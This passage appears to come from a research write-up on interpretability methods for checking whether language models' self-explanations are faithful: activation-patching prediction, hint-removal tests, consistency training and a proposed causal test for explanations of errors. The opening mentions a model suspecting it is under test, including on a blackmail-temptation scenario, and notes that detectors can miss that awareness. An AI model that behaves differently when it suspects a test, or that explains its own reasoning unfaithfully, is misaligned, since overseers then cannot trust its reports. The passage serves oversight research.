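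The researchers point out that the percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A response counts as aware if just one of 50 explanations indicates awareness, so a low rate per token becomes a high rate per response. If 5% of tokens had such an explanation, 92% of responses would count as aware. Sampling can also miss awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the NLA detected it.

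### Training explainers on the results of interventions

In these tests, researchers looked for an intervention that bore on an explanation they already had. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, worked the other way round. They ran many interventions first and trained explainers to predict the results. The explainers had three tasks:

- **Describing features.** Given an internal direction, say what kinds of text activate it. The right answers came from existing automatically generated labels.
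- **Predicting activation patching.** Given a prompt and a replacement activation, say whether the model's output will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the removal of a hint.** Given a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A", say whether the answer will change without the hint, and to what.

Activation patching provides the right answers for the second task without human judgment. The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", then rerun the first prompt, replacing some of its activations with those from the second. The right answer for that prompt, token and set of layers is whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". The researchers balance the examples so that the output changes about half the time.

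These are the results for explaining Qwen3-8B, as percentages:

| Task and measure | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: whole prediction right | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching: whether the output changes (F1) | 80.2 | 73.9 | 24.4 |
| Patching: what the output is | 71.0 | 65.4 | 18.8 |
| Hint: whole prediction right | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
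| Hint: whether the answer changes (F1) | 87.0 | 70.5 | 44.4 |
| Hint: what the answer is | 90.6 | 71.6 | 35.3 |

F1 combines the share of real changes that an explainer predicts with the share of its predicted changes that are real. The score here averages F1 for changed outputs with F1 for unchanged outputs. The untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, so training made a large difference.

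Qwen predicted its own behavior better than Llama did on every measure. Li and colleagues call this privileged access. But Llama's scores show that much of the task doesn't require privileged access. For example, an explainer that recognizes Rome in the replacement activation can guess "Italy" from general knowledge.

The feature-description results suggest that the explaining model's similarity to the target matters more than whether it is the target itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when describing its own features, while its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, a statistical tie. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations. The patching and hint comparisons in the table did not include such a close relative.

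A prediction that the output will change to "Italy" is a causal claim that researchers can check exactly, which makes it easier to verify than anything an NLA writes about a model's motives. But it covers only one replacement and doesn't explain why the output changes. The ability to make such predictions may also be narrow, since neither Qwen nor Llama had an advantage in predicting itself in CHIVE's tests on ordinary conversations.

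### Making explanations consistent with behavior

Training on interventions is one case of a wider proposal by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Position*, they argue that developers should train models on how their responses fit together, not only on each response separately. They define a function φ that scores a set of questions and answers, for example 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. For a self-description, φ compares the behavior described with the model's actual behavior. The score would be −1 if, according to the self-description, a user's opinion wouldn't affect the model's answer, but the answer changed when the user stated one.

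*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar definition. Researchers change something in the prompt, and the model's explanation is faithful if it mentions the change when the change altered the decision and omits it otherwise. This is easy to measure and would suit cases where a hint causes an error.

Consistency has two limits here. First, a model can become more consistent by changing its behavior to fit its description. Pres and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, and it may improve later answers, but it doesn't explain an error the model has already made. Second, a model can be right about a cause without detecting it. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that a model could pass every behavioral test even though its explanation never draws on the state that caused the answer. For example, it might have learned that it usually follows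 hints on hard questions. A general rule like this may be enough for predicting the model's behavior, but it isn't a reliable account of what happened in one particular answer, because it will be wrong about the exceptions.

### A test for explanations of errors

Researchers could combine these methods to test directly whether an explanation identifies the cause of a wrong answer. A reader would use the explanation to predict which internal change would correct the answer, and researchers would then make that change. Hu and Greenblatt's steering experiment on mathematics problems came close to this test, but edits from other problems corrected almost as many answers. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the reader should have to predict more than the correction.

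Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that contains Basel, and it answers "Vienna". The explanation indicates that the model has placed Basel in Austria. The test could then go as follows:

1. The reader predicts that changing "Austria" to "Switzerland" will make the model answer "Bern", and that changing it to "Italy" will make it answer "Rome". The edits must not contain the names of these capitals, or they could work in the same way as "mouse".
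2. A second reader makes predictions from the conversation alone.
3. Researchers steer with each edit. They also repeat the test with vectors taken from the model's own activations for questions about Switzerland and Italy, so that the result doesn't depend on the reconstructor.
4. They compare these changes with random vectors of the same length, edits from other questions, and edits to an unrelated claim in the same explanation.

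If the model answers "Bern" after the first change and "Rome" after the second, its representation of the country probably determines the answer, as the explanation implies. If it answers "Bern" after every change, it probably already encoded the right answer and recovered it when disturbed. If its answer never changes, the model may not use that state, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

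Comparing readers who see the explanation with readers who see only the conversation shows whether the explanation adds anything useful. In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, the predicted answer might appear 40 times with edits based on explanations, 15 times with edits from other questions, and 38 times with edits based on the conversation alone. The explanations would then be causally faithful in a fair number of cases but would add almost nothing to a careful reading of the conversation.

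Researchers should also count the errors for which the explanation offers nothing to change, since dropping them would make the explanations look better than they are. They should run the same test on correct answers to equally hard questions. If a model correctly answers "Bern", changing "Switzerland" to "Austria" in the explanation should produce "Vienna". This result would support causal faithfulness as much as a corrected error does, but would not show that the explanations track errors.
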